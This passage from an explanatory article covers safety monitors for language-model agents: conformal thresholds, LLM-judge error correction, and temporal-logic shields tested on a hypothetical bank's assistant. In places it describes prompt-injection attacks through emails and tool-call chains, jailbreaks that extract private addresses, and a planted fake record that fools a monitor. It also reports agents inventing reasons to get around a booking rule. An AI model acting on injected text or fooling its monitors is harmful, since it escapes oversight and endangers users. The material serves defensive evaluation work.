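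With n = 500 and d = 1%, nR + 1 can be at most 5.01, so at most 4 sessions may fail. Suppose the lowest scores in the six worst sessions are 0.04, 0.09, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31 and 0.38. At a threshold of 0.31, the first four sessions fail, which gives 5/501, or just under 1%. At any higher threshold the fifth would fail too, giving 6/501, or 1.2%. So the shield blocks every email that scores 0.31 or more, and the chance that the next session fails is at most 1%.

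The added 1 stands for the next session, which the bank can't see yet and so assumes will fail. With fewer than 99 past sessions, that one assumed failure would exceed the 1% limit, and the method would require the bank to block everything. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) points out that this assumption can be too pessimistic for strict settings, and shows how to reduce some of the excess caution.

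The proof starts by pooling the 500 past sessions with the next one and finding the highest threshold at which at most 5 of the 501 fail. If the next session is equally likely to be any of the 501, the chance that it fails at this threshold is at most 5/501. The bank can't see the next session, so it chooses its threshold by assuming that this session fails. The threshold it chooses is therefore never higher than the pooled one, and since lowering the threshold never turns a success into a failure, the 5/501 bound still holds.

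### An average over calibration sets

The 1% is an average over the calibration data (here, the 500 past sessions) as well as over the next session, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If many banks each drew 500 sessions and set their thresholds this way, their average failure rate would be at most 1%. A bank with an unlucky sample could have a higher rate and wouldn't know.

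If sessions are independent, no two scores are equal, and personal data is frequent enough for the limit to matter, about 44% of banks would have a true failure rate above 1%, and about 3% would have one above 2%. A bank that wants 95% confidence in its own threshold can let only 1 of the 500 sessions fail, instead of 4. I think a regulator would usually want this stricter version, because it is supervising one bank and not the average of many.

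### When future sessions aren't like past ones

The proof assumed that the next session was equally likely to be any of the 501. Statisticians call the sessions exchangeable if reordering them wouldn't change the probability of any outcome. Independent sessions from one unchanging source are exchangeable. The classifier also has to stay fixed, so the bank can't retrain it on the calibration sessions and keep the threshold.

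A new version of the assistant breaks this assumption because it writes different emails. If the mix of leaks changes, the classifier's miss rate can rise sharply. A threshold that was right for the old version therefore provides no guarantee for the new one.

New customers can also push the failure rate above the bound. Suppose 0.5% of sessions in European languages fail and 5% of sessions in Hindi do. If a tenth of the bank's sessions are in Hindi, the overall rate is 0.95%, which is within the bound. If the bank expands and the Hindi share grows to 40%, the overall rate rises to 2.3%. Even before the expansion, the bound did little for Hindi speakers, because it applied to the average across all customers and one in 20 Hindi sessions still failed.

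The guarantee is harder to quantify when someone is trying to get a weapons recipe. A user who finds a phrasing that works will use it again and perhaps publish it, so no sample of past sessions can represent the next one.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that aren't exchangeable. But any such correction needs some knowledge of how the new sessions differ from the old ones, and the bank has none on the day it releases a new assistant.

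The shield can also break the guarantee by changing the course of a session. The past sessions ran without it, and once it blocks an email, the assistant may write another, which takes the session on a course that isn't in the logs. A stricter threshold may then cause more leaks. In the earlier case where half of all drafts broke the rule and the assistant redrew until one passed, 4.9% of delivered emails were leaks. If a stricter threshold cut misses from 5% to 4% but raised false alarms from 2% to 40%, that share would rise to 6.3%, because the shield would reject many more of the harmless drafts.

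Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can miss its target by almost any amount if a stricter setting can increase the loss. They suggest counting a session as a failure at one setting if it fails at that setting or any stricter one. More recent work drops the requirement that stricter settings never increase the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces it with a condition on the stability of the algorithm that picks the setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) allows any bounded loss over a finite list of settings, with some extra risk that grows with the logarithm of the number of settings and shrinks as the calibration sample grows. With any of these methods, the bank still doesn't know what its assistant would have written after a block that never happened.

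The bank could avoid the problem by having the shield end the session at the first blocked email and pass the customer to an employee, so that the assistant never gets to react. The session is then the same as the unshielded one up to the block, so the bank can tell from the old logs what would have happened at every threshold. A stricter threshold only ends sessions earlier, which can't add leaks. If the shield lets sessions continue after a block, the bank can instead pick a threshold by any method, switch the shield on, and apply the zero-failure rule to fresh sessions.

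### Estimating the violation rate in old logs

A bank may also want to know how often its assistant broke a rule last year. The labeller and the monitor can process a million sessions, which is too many for people to read, and staff can then correct the count of violations for known error rates. These must be the error rates for verdicts on whole sessions, not for single labels.

Suppose the monitor flags 2% of sessions. It flags 90% of the sessions that really contain a violation (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of the others (its specificity), so b is 10% and a is 1%. If p is the true share of sessions with a violation, the flagged share follows the same formula as the refusal rate of Anthropic's classifiers:

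`flagged share = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a`

Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

`p = (flagged share − a) / (1 − a − b) = (0.02 − 0.01) / 0.89 ≈ 1.1%`

Of 2,000 flags in 100,000 sessions, about 1,010 would be right and 990 wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction for language-model judges.

The corrected violation rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate a, which the bank has to estimate. If staff read 500 harmless sessions and find that the monitor flagged 5, they estimate a at 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Over that interval, the corrected violation rate falls from 1.9% to zero. So *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate, and a way to divide the human labelling between positive and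 negative cases to narrow that interval.

The interval can be too wide to support a finding. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer put the difference between two experimental conditions at 11.3 percentage points. The correction reduced this to 3.2 points, closer to the 7.0 points that the study's main rater found. But the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points once it included the uncertainty in the scorer's error rates, so the corrected data couldn't establish which condition scored higher.

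The formula can break down at low rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a specificity of 96.8%, measured on 94 cases. If such a judge flags less than 3.2% of cases, the corrected rate is negative, and the paper sets it to zero. The bank's 2% would fall in that range. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions for real customers, reports a more worrying case. Its judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and no correction can recover violations from a judge that never flags any.

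The correction also becomes unstable when a + b is close to 1, which means the judge hardly distinguishes violations from harmless sessions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that error rates measured on one model's output apply to another's only if the judge makes the same errors on both.

### Does an imperfect judge add anything to human readers?

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test. People label a small random sample to estimate the judge's error rates, and the judge labels a much larger sample. Replacing p with d in the formula for the flagged share gives the share of sessions the judge would flag on average if the true violation rate were d.

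The system passes only if the judge flags clearly less than that. The required margin accounts for chance in which sessions the judge labelled, in the estimate of a, and in the estimate of b. Feng and colleagues prove that the test limits the risk of certifying an unsafe system even though staff had to estimate the judge's error rates.

They also found that every practical method they compared, all of which had to estimate the judge's error rates, did worse than a test given the exact rates. Using a poor judge could give a worse result than using human labels alone. They illustrate this with a tolerated failure rate of 25%, far above the bank's 1%.

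At 1%, the judge helps only if it is very good. Suppose staff read 5,000 random sessions and the judge, which catches 90% of violations, labels another 100,000. The table gives the highest true violation rate at which the system would still pass about half the time, so higher is better. The figures come from Feng and colleagues' formula and the usual normal approximation for the human sample, which is rough when false alarms are this rare.

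| Evidence | Highest violation rate with an even chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Human readers alone | 0.77% |
| With a judge that has a 1% false-alarm rate | 0.72% |
| With a judge that has a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 0.87% |

The judge with the 1% false-alarm rate adds 100,000 labels but makes the test slightly worse. This is because staff can't measure its false alarms any more precisely than they can measure the violations.

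Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two error rates separately. It starts with the violation rate in the sample that people labeled, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rate on the large sample and its flag rate on the labeled one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a newer version that chooses how much weight to give this adjustment, so a useless judge gets almost none. Feng and colleagues concede that their method has somewhat less statistical power, but they prefer it because staff can see whether misses or false alarms are the problem.

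### Lumos: certificates that depend on a judge

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) created *Lumos*, a programming language for certifying the behaviour of language-model systems by random testing. An engineer describes the kinds of prompt to draw and the condition the replies must meet. The program draws independent samples and computes a confidence interval for the share of replies that pass.

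One of their examples tests whole conversations. The program picks a random chain of three related questions that invite harmful answers and puts them to the model in order. The conversation passes only if a judge finds each of the three replies safe, a condition written `G safe` in temporal logic. Each conversation counts as one trial, so the replies within it can depend on one another, as in the bank's session test.

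Chaudhary and colleagues took a version of this test from an earlier study in which GPT-4o was the judge. They keep judges outside the Lumos language and say that the results are "inherently sensitive" to the judges' accuracy, but Lumos doesn't correct for judges' errors. If the judge catches only 80% of unsafe conversations, 299 conversations without a flag give an upper bound of 1.25% on the true rate of unsafe conversations, rather than 1%. Lumos also requires a judge to behave the same way throughout the test, which may not hold if a provider updates its model halfway through.

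Their driving test avoids this problem with labels because a simulator generates each scene, so the right answer is known. When asked whether a right turn was possible on a clear road, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL answered correctly in 78% to 88% of scenes in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain (95% intervals from 200 samples each). The clear-weather certificate is valid, but it would badly mislead anyone who relied on it in the rain.

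Results can also change with the definition of failure. Chaudhary and colleagues used jailbreak instructions to try to get two models to reveal private email addresses. When they sampled one reply per prompt, both models kept the address private 94% to 99% of the time. When they instead bounded the probability over all the replies a model could give, the average range for one of the models, Qwen-3, was only 52% to 76%.

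### Automated Reasoning checks: soundness as a percentage

Amazon Web Services sells a guardrail called Automated Reasoning checks, which combines a language model with formal logic much as the bank's monitor does. Language models translate a written policy into logical rules and a chatbot's answer into logical claims. A solver, a program that decides whether one statement follows from others, then checks the claims against the rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reports "99% soundness" in its abstract. In logic a proof system is either sound or not, but here soundness is a measured percentage because the translation can be wrong even when the solver is right.

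A version of the paper by An, Bayless and colleagues gives the details. They define soundness as 1 minus the number of false approvals divided by all decisions. The guardrail wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives 99.4%. The same results look different by other measures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Soundness: decisions that weren't false approvals | 99.4% |
| Precision: approvals that were right | 94.4% |
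| False-alarm rate for "valid": bad answers that it approved | 1.8% |
| Recall: good answers that it approved | 14.9% |

A guardrail that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, so An and colleagues also report recall. They defend soundness as a measure because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to get a wrong approval, and because an answer without approval can be revised or sent to an employee. That is reasonable for a company that handles thousands of requests a day. But a person who has just received an approved answer cares about precision, the share of approvals that are correct, and roughly one approval in 18 was wrong.

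The 1,689 decisions come from 563 question-answer pairs, each run three times. If all the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on false approvals would be about 1.0%. If the three runs of each pair always agreed, there would effectively be roughly three failures in 563 trials, and the upper bound would be about 1.4%. The claim of more than 99% soundness is therefore true of the sample, but the tests don't quite establish it for future requests, even of the same kind.

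The guardrail approves an answer only if translations by three language models agree. Requiring agreement cut the share of bad answers approved from 4.8% to 1.8%, but also cut recall from 28.0% to 14.9%. If the three translations had erred independently, the share would have fallen to about 0.01%. One likely reason it didn't is that all three rely on the same translation of the policy, which nobody had checked by hand in this experiment.

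After people checked and revised the translated policy for an airline's refund rules, measured soundness rose from 96.8% to 100%. But the test had only 62 decisions, so the zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of 4.7% on false approvals. Only 18 of the 62 answers deserved rejection, and for those alone the upper bound is 15%. The reviewers had also run some of the tests while revising the policy, and only about a third were new.

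An and colleagues made most of the bad answers in the larger test by altering good ones, for instance by deleting a condition or reversing a yes to a no. They note that these altered answers may not capture the mistakes real chatbots make. The bank would have the same problem if it tested its labeller on leaks its own staff wrote.

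## Does a temporal formula do better than a model that judges the whole conversation?

Instead of using formulas, the bank could give a language-model judge its policy in plain English and the record of a whole session, and ask which rules the assistant broke. A judge is quick to set up, and nobody has to choose propositions or write temporal logic. But it makes mistakes, so the bank needs to know whether a labeller with a monitor would make fewer.

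### Auditing simulated agents

Alamdari and colleagues tested both approaches on logs of language-model agents in three text-based environments. The agent plans a truck's delivery of 20 packages in the first, cooks a meal in the second, and takes measurements with a thermometer in the third. The agents had the rules in their prompts but sometimes broke them. The truck environment had 27 rules, many of them about order, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. Cooking had four rules. The thermometer task had five, one of which required an agent that opened a door to go through it at the next step.

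They audited the logs in four ways:

- A judge read the log and the rules.
- A judge also saw examples of agents keeping and breaking each rule.
- A judge saw the examples and a correct list of the propositions that held at every step.
- A model labelled the propositions at each step, and the resetting monitor worked out the verdicts.

The labeller with a monitor had the highest F1 in all three environments, averaged over 40 runs. Even small models used as labellers beat the largest models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

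In the third method, the judges had every relevant fact and were instructed to treat it as true, but their F1 still didn't reliably improve. Their main difficulty was therefore keeping track of events rather than recognising them.

Delivering 20 packages takes about 60 loading, unloading and delivery steps, so a judge had to check about 60 steps against 27 rules, or more than 1,600 pairs, in a single answer. A judge for a bank with three rules would have much less to check.

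### How good were the labels?

Alamdari and colleagues also measured how often each model labelled a proposition correctly.

| Labeller | Trucks | Cooking | Thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

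The truck results are odd because six models of very different sizes scored within two percentage points of each other. A likely reason is that the models had to judge whether a given action satisfies a proposition without seeing the earlier actions. Some of the truck rules depend on which parts of the truck are free, and a model of any size would need the earlier actions to work that out.

The labeller with a monitor still came first on the truck logs, although only 78% of its labels were right. By the union bound, almost every log must have been at risk of containing a wrong label. But F1 counts each violation found, a wrong label affects only the rules that use it, and the resets limit how long its effect lasts. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the judges did badly than that the labels were good, and a bank could hardly accept a labeller with this error rate.

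### The monitor supplied the answer key

Alamdari and colleagues determined the correct verdicts by running the same monitor on perfect labels, which code extracted from the state of each environment. Every error of the combined system was therefore a labelling error. If a formula mistranslated a rule, the reference verdicts contained the same mistake, so it counted against the judges and not against the monitor.

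The monitor's conventions can also lower a judge's score. One thermometer rule forbids looking around twice in a row. The obvious formula is `G(look implies X not look)`. If an agent looks around three times in a row, the monitor reports a violation at the second look, resets, and treats the third look as if it were the first. A sensible judge would flag both the second and the third, but the third would count as a false alarm under the answer key. This probably accounts for only a small part of the gap, but an answer key made by human readers would have been fairer.

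The propositions were also much easier than the bank's. Whether an agent opened a door or loaded a package has a definite answer, and nearly all the models labelled such events with about 98% accuracy, except in the truck environment. None of the propositions resembled `uplift_request`, on which careful readers may disagree. The experiments show that a monitor can track clear events better than these judges could, but they did not test whether it would still do better with contested labels.

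### What makes judges lose track

A second set of experiments used artificial logs that were trivial to label. Each step was a sentence such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", and the models had to decide whether the whole log satisfied a rule. The simple rule was `F (A and X F B)`, meaning A happens and B happens at some later step. The complex rule was a branching tree of 16 possible sequences, any of which would satisfy it. Half of the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

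| What increased | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Smaller models got worse from a gap of about 10 and ended near chance, while frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models got worse too, and smaller ones fell to chance |
| Rules to check at once, from 1 to 20 | Accuracy fell, most clearly for smaller models | Frontier models got worse too |
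| Things described at each step | Smaller models got worse, while frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models got worse too |

Alamdari and colleagues also tried each of seven rule patterns in informal English, precise English, and precise English with the temporal formula. None of these wordings reliably helped, so putting a formula in a judge's prompt is no substitute for running a program that evaluates it.

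In the first row, the logs got longer as the gap between the two events grew, so the models may have struggled with the length of the log and not with the gap. The models also date from 2024 and 2025 and had no tools. Newer ones may cope with longer logs or more complex rules. A judge with tools could also write a small program to track the events, but that program would itself be a monitor.

The bank's Rule 3 is closer to the simple rule than to the complex one, because it only requires consent to come before an email with personal data. Frontier models handled that kind of ordering well even across long gaps, so ordering alone is a weak reason for the bank to prefer a monitor to a frontier judge. The case for a monitor is stronger if the judge is a small, cheap model, if the bank has 20 rules, or if its rules have many steps.

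### Tracking what the conversation has revised

Memory matters most when later messages change what earlier ones established. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly but without temporal formulas. A language model sorts each utterance into one or more of eight operations, such as observing, supporting or revising a claim. Ordinary software then records what each claim depends on and whether it still stands. If someone withdraws a premise, the software finds every conclusion that depended on it.

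In one test, five models answered questions about the current facts in a long stream where later facts replaced many earlier ones. The models answered 46% to 95% of the simple questions correctly with a system that retrieved relevant facts without tracking which were out of date, and 94% to 98% with the tracking software. On questions that required linking several facts, accuracy rose from 4–13% to 64–74%.

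For those results, the software received the benchmark's updates in structured form, so it had correct labels. When He and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the updates from raw text instead, accuracy changed by at most 1.5 percentage points in the two shorter streams, which they tested with three of the models. But the facts in this benchmark are written plainly. On a 13-turn conversation between engineers, GPT-4o identified exactly the right set of operations in only 52% of turns, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, did so in 63%. Deciding whether `consent` is true is more like interpreting that conversation than extracting plainly written facts.

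The tracking system's advantage over retrieval also disappeared when the evidence for a question had not changed. On long open-ended conversations, the system scored 0.249 against retrieval's 0.202 on questions whose evidence was later revised, and 0.347 against 0.353 on the others.

In a further test, GPT-4o received the correct dependencies and had to identify which conclusions would no longer hold if a premise were withdrawn. With only the relevant chain, about 550 tokens long, it matched the software in all 64 cases. With the full record of 51,000 tokens, it was right in 61 cases and listed one extra conclusion in each of the other three. Exact tracking therefore adds little accuracy when the record is short and already well organised.

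### A rule about history needs a recorded history

A temporal formula can take an earlier event into account only if that event is in the log. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested temporal rules on recorded runs from two security benchmarks. In AgentDojo, attackers try to take control of an agent by putting malicious text in emails and other content. In STAC, each attack is a series of tool calls that look harmless individually.

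The study labelled tool calls, for example as payments or approvals, by keywords in the tool's name rather than with a language model. Five rules had the same form as the bank's Rule 3, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting data, making a payment or sending information out.

| Recorded runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's AgentDojo runs in which the attack succeeded | 70.1% |
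| STAC attack chains | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o's harmless AgentDojo runs | 29.3% |

The temporal part of the rules contributed almost nothing to these results. No AgentDojo run contained an approval, because the user writes one message and the agent then works alone. `O approved` was therefore always false, and each rule amounted to "never take this kind of action", which a list of keywords could enforce just as well. Only 6 of the 483 STAC chains contained an approval.

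The machine-checked proof behind one monitor made no difference either, since all four monitors flagged the same 347 STAC chains. The reasoning term in the earlier two-term bound was already zero, and all the remaining errors came from the labels, the logs or the choice of rules.

The formula helped where the log contained useful history. A revised banking rule flagged a payment only if the payee had never appeared in earlier account data, a check that a per-call guardrail couldn't make. On GPT-4o's runs, the share of harmless runs flagged fell from 44% to 24%, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. GPT-4o had only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the revision removed 75 false alarms.

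An attacker can also exploit such a memory. When the researchers planted a single line that looked like an account record, the monitor accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. When they required the payee to appear in the answer to a lookup the agent had actually made, the share fell to zero, with no change in detection or false alarms. The two versions gave the same results on logs without an attacker, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the weakness. The stricter version could still fail if an attacker forged a matching lookup or took over the tool that answers it.

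Even keyword labels had a version of the bank's false-consent problem. The keyword "ack", meant to find acknowledgements, also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. The monitor counted calls to those tools as approvals, which allowed later risky actions. Correcting this and a related mistake raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

The bank's sessions should contain more events for temporal rules to check, since its customers can reply. The same study examined 1,980 customer-service runs from a third benchmark, τ-bench. In 52.5% of them, the user explicitly gave permission before the agent changed anything. But the permissions were in the users' messages, not in tool calls, so a bank would again need a labeller to interpret them.

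### Acting on the verdicts

Elkoussy and Perez's *AgentLTL* also takes its labels from code, so its experiments test enforcement without labelling errors. Elkoussy and Perez gave seven models 12 kinds of procedure to carry out with simple arithmetic tools, and ran each model 360 times in each setting. Their compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies.

All seven models did worst on the rules about the overall order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the ordering checks.

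The mild shield, which lets a blocked call through if the agent repeats it, raised compliance for five of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained the most, rising from 0.596 to 0.867. The other two models, which already scored well, got slightly worse. Under the strict shield, which ends a run after three violations of the same rule, three models scored lower than with no shield because stopping the run denied them the chance to recover. Correct labels therefore don't guarantee that a shield improves behaviour.

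Alamdari and colleagues tried to prevent violations. Their monitor simulated the agent's next three steps several times and intervened when the predicted risk was too high. It drew new outputs, added a reminder to the prompt, or took the next action from a copy of the model that had been given the rules but not the task. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these interventions lowered the violation rate without a significant loss in task performance.

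That is a lenient standard for any single combination. If none of the three methods had any effect, the best of them would still, by chance, beat the unassisted agent about three times in four. Success in every combination is better evidence. Alamdari and colleagues counted the violations using perfect labels, but they don't say which labeller the intervening monitor used. If the monitor also had perfect labels, the bank should expect smaller gains.

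Elkoussy and Perez also used compliance as a training reward. On the 360 benchmark tasks, a small model's compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and its share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. These gains can't all be attributed to the formulas, because half of the reward came from correct answers and similarity to a reference solution. Code supplied the labels, so the model also had no classifier mistakes to exploit. An assistant that the bank trains against its `personal_data` classifier would have them.

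### When a formula and a judge disagree

An exact formula may still measure something other than what people care about. Elkoussy and Perez tested this on 1,917 runs in which agents answered questions about where a piece of code was defined. Their formula required every name, file path and number in the answer to appear in an earlier tool result. A language-model judge decided whether the record supported every factual claim in the answer.

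The formula and the judge agreed on 77.6% of the runs, mostly because both rejected most answers. Cohen's kappa was only 0.09, which means their agreement was close to what chance would produce. The formula accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge accepted 6.4%. Part of the difference came from refusals, which the formula accepts automatically because they contain no names to check.

Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treated the formula's condition as necessary but not sufficient for accepting an answer, but their figures don't support this. If the judge had accepted only answers that also passed the formula, the judge and the formula would have agreed on 85.5% of the runs. They agreed on 77.6%, so fewer than half of the answers that the judge accepted can have passed the formula. Without human labels, we can't tell which was right more often.

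### Which of the bank's rules would gain

Rule 1 would gain very little from a temporal formula, because it needs no memory of earlier steps. Checking each email separately helps, because a judge that reads a hundred steps at once may overlook one, but a few lines of ordinary code can loop through the emails without temporal logic.

Rule 3 uses the monitor's memory, but it also creates more opportunities for error. In the earlier example, a labeller with a 1% false-alarm rate for `consent` wrongly recorded consent in 18% of 20-turn sessions where the customer hadn't given it. The bank could instead ask a judge once, when the assistant tries to send the email, whether the customer has agreed to it. The judge would make fewer of these errors if it wrongly answered yes in less than 18% of such sessions. It could also account for a customer changing her mind, which the monitor's stored bit ignores.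 If the labeller's false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the threshold would fall to 2%, and it would be much harder for the judge to do better than the monitor.

The bank could move this question into the formula as a new proposition. It could then go further, until the labeller decided everything:

| Formula | What the labeller decides | What the monitor adds |
|---|---|---|
| `G((send_external and personal_data) implies O consent)` | Whether this message gives consent | Memory of earlier consent |
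| `G((send_external and personal_data) implies consent_in_force)` | Whether the customer's consent, as things stand, covers this email | A combination of labels from one step |
| `G not unauthorised_disclosure` | Whether this email breaks the policy | Nothing except a record that it happened |

In the last row, the proposition already states the verdict, so at each email the monitor just repeats the labeller's answer to the whole question. The monitor is still sound in the sense of the earlier theorem, but if the bank advertised this system as formally verified, customers would in fact be relying on a language-model judge.

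The same thing can happen less visibly when the verdict is in a proposition's definition rather than its name. Suppose the bank defines `procedure` as "technical detail that the assistant should not give in this conversation". The labeller then has to decide whether the policy allows the reply, and the rest of Rule 2 hardly matters. A useful check is whether someone who has never seen the policy could label the proposition from its definition. They could label `send_external` this way, but not `unauthorised_disclosure`.

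Rule 2 falls between these cases. The monitor usefully records that an uplift request occurred, but nearly all of the judgement is needed to recognise the request and the procedure. Rules about the type of action are little help with harmful content. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, the same five rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records in R-Judge, another security benchmark, and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe cases involved problems such as leaked private information or bad advice, which don't show up in tool names.

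The bank can find out how much a monitor would help with its own policy. Staff would read a few hundred sessions, label the propositions and decide which sessions broke a rule. They would then give those labels to a judge. A monitor could remove any mistakes the judge still made. If there were none, the bank would do better to work on the labeller instead. Running the monitor on the same labels would also test the formula, because any verdict that differed from the staff's would point to a bad translation or an inconsistent reading.

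### Reasons other than accuracy

A monitor always gives the same verdict on the same labelled trace, but a judge may give a different one when it is run again or after the provider updates the model. A language-model labeller can also change its answers, so the bank gets repeatable verdicts only if it stores the labels with each session. Storing them also lets the bank check last year's sessions against a new rule without running a language model again, as long as the rule is built from existing propositions.

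The monitor's record also shows which label caused a false alarm, whereas a judge's explanation may not describe how the model reached its verdict. *CaMeLoT* uses a similar record before an agent acts. It checks a proposed plan against temporal rules, using labels that code derives from the plan. If the plan could break a rule, the checker returns a sequence of steps that would break it, and the language model uses that sequence to repair the plan.

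Formulas are also easier to change than a trained classifier. A judge's prompt is just as easy to edit, but the tests with up to 20 rules suggest that adding a rule to the prompt can make the judge less accurate on the old ones. Adding a formula doesn't change the other formulas' verdicts. However, the change is easy only if the new rule uses existing propositions. If the bank replaced Rule 1 with Rule 3, it could keep its tests of `personal_data` but would have to build and test a labeller for `consent`.

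Whether labelling is cheaper than using a judge depends on how often the bank uses the labels. A labeller has to process every step, while a judge can read a session once. He and colleagues measured a similar trade-off for their interpreter. It used about 495,000 tokens to process one stream of facts, and after about 15 questions it had saved that many tokens compared with giving a model the whole stream each time. A bank that checks each session once against three rules may find a judge cheaper, unless a small model is good enough to do the labelling.

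## How can a policy be written so that less depends on the classifier?

The bank can choose which labels its monitor needs. Code labels `send_external` almost perfectly, while a model makes mistakes on `personal_data`, so moving a proposition from the model to code removes a source of wrong verdicts. Each move also has a drawback, because the new rule may forbid more, cover less or require more from the customer.

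### Rules about tool calls only

The most thorough option is to write rules only about facts that code can read from tool calls and databases. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system for such rules, which engineers write with operators such as `Before`, `After`, `Forall` and `Exists`. Under one rule, a shop's assistant can open an order only if it has already looked up the customer successfully by email and the order belongs to that customer. Code checks ownership in the shop's database, so no model has to infer it from the conversation.

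Agent-C applies the rules while the model is writing a tool call:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C looks up any database facts that the rules mention.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls, and a solver decides whether the longer record satisfies the rules.
4. If it does, the call runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

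If code labels every call correctly, the miss rate is zero, so resampling adds no risk of letting a violation through, however many draws are taken. Resampling does add that risk when the labeller is fallible.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. Conformance to the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose less, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* has the same conformance figures but lower completion rates with Agent-C, 69.3% for Claude and 64.3% for GPT-5.

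The 100% figure covers tool calls, judged against rules that someone had already formalised. Since Agent-C blocks every call that breaks those rules, a correct implementation should score 100% with any model, including one that completes no tasks. The figure also depends on how the policy was translated into formulas. The shop's policy allows refunds to "an existing gift card", but the published formula accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". Agent-C also enforces obligations less strongly than prohibitions. If an `After` rule requires a call that the agent never makes, Agent-C can only end the session with an error.

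The bank could use this language for its rules about checking identity and freezing cards, but not for `procedure` or for consent that a customer types in a message, because Agent-C's record contains only tool calls, their results and database facts. A rule in this language could search the text of an email for account numbers, but it couldn't recognise the teacher on Mill Lane.

### Fewer wrong labels, but missing rules

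*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes a similar system, ContrAgent, whose propositions concern tools, arguments, permissions and counts. Two of its three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software it builds on. They tested it on SOPBench, which sets customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking. The agent should complete some of the tasks and refuse others. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

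| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The judge blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent, but it also blocked most of the permitted ones. So for rules that code can check, the main benefit of using code in this test was fewer false alarms.

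ContrAgent caught 75.1% of 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken a procedure. Correcting every label of the most influential proposition, whether the main action had succeeded, raised that only to 75.4%. The paper attributes the remaining quarter to gaps in the rules. If a bank removes its classifier, its errors may likewise come from situations that no rule covers.

Rules with better coverage can catch many more unsafe records. The five general rules from the previous section flagged 23.6% of R-Judge's unsafe records, while ContrAgent, with rules based on R-Judge's own list of risks, found 87.0%. Rules tailored to a benchmark may do worse elsewhere. The records that ContrAgent missed were harmful because of their meaning rather than the procedure.

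Restricting a policy to checkable rules can also give trivial ones too much weight. On τ²-bench, another customer-service test, ContrAgent checked 37 rules that code could decide. Claude 3.7 scored 0% on the share of tasks completed in all four attempts without a violation. In 97% to 99% of its successful runs, it had written to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which one of the rules forbade. Without that rule, its score rose to between 19% and 59%, depending on the field.

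### A language model for free text only

A less drastic option keeps a language model but gives it less to decide. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a travel manual that allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is free. Before the agent starts, a labeller turns the customer's request into a structured record (Toronto to Chicago, business class, not urgent). When a tool replies in free text, the labeller picks one label from a short list, such as "500 km or more", or picks none, and code decides everything else.

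The system, MENTOR, also controls who can establish a fact. When a booking tool replied that business class required an urgent reason, unshielded agents often invented one. MENTOR blocked invented reasons because it accepts a reason only if the customer gave it in the request.

MENTOR also works out in advance which calls would leave no permitted way to finish the task. It blocks those calls and suggests another that makes progress. The bank's conflicting rules on fraud reports and identity lacked this check.

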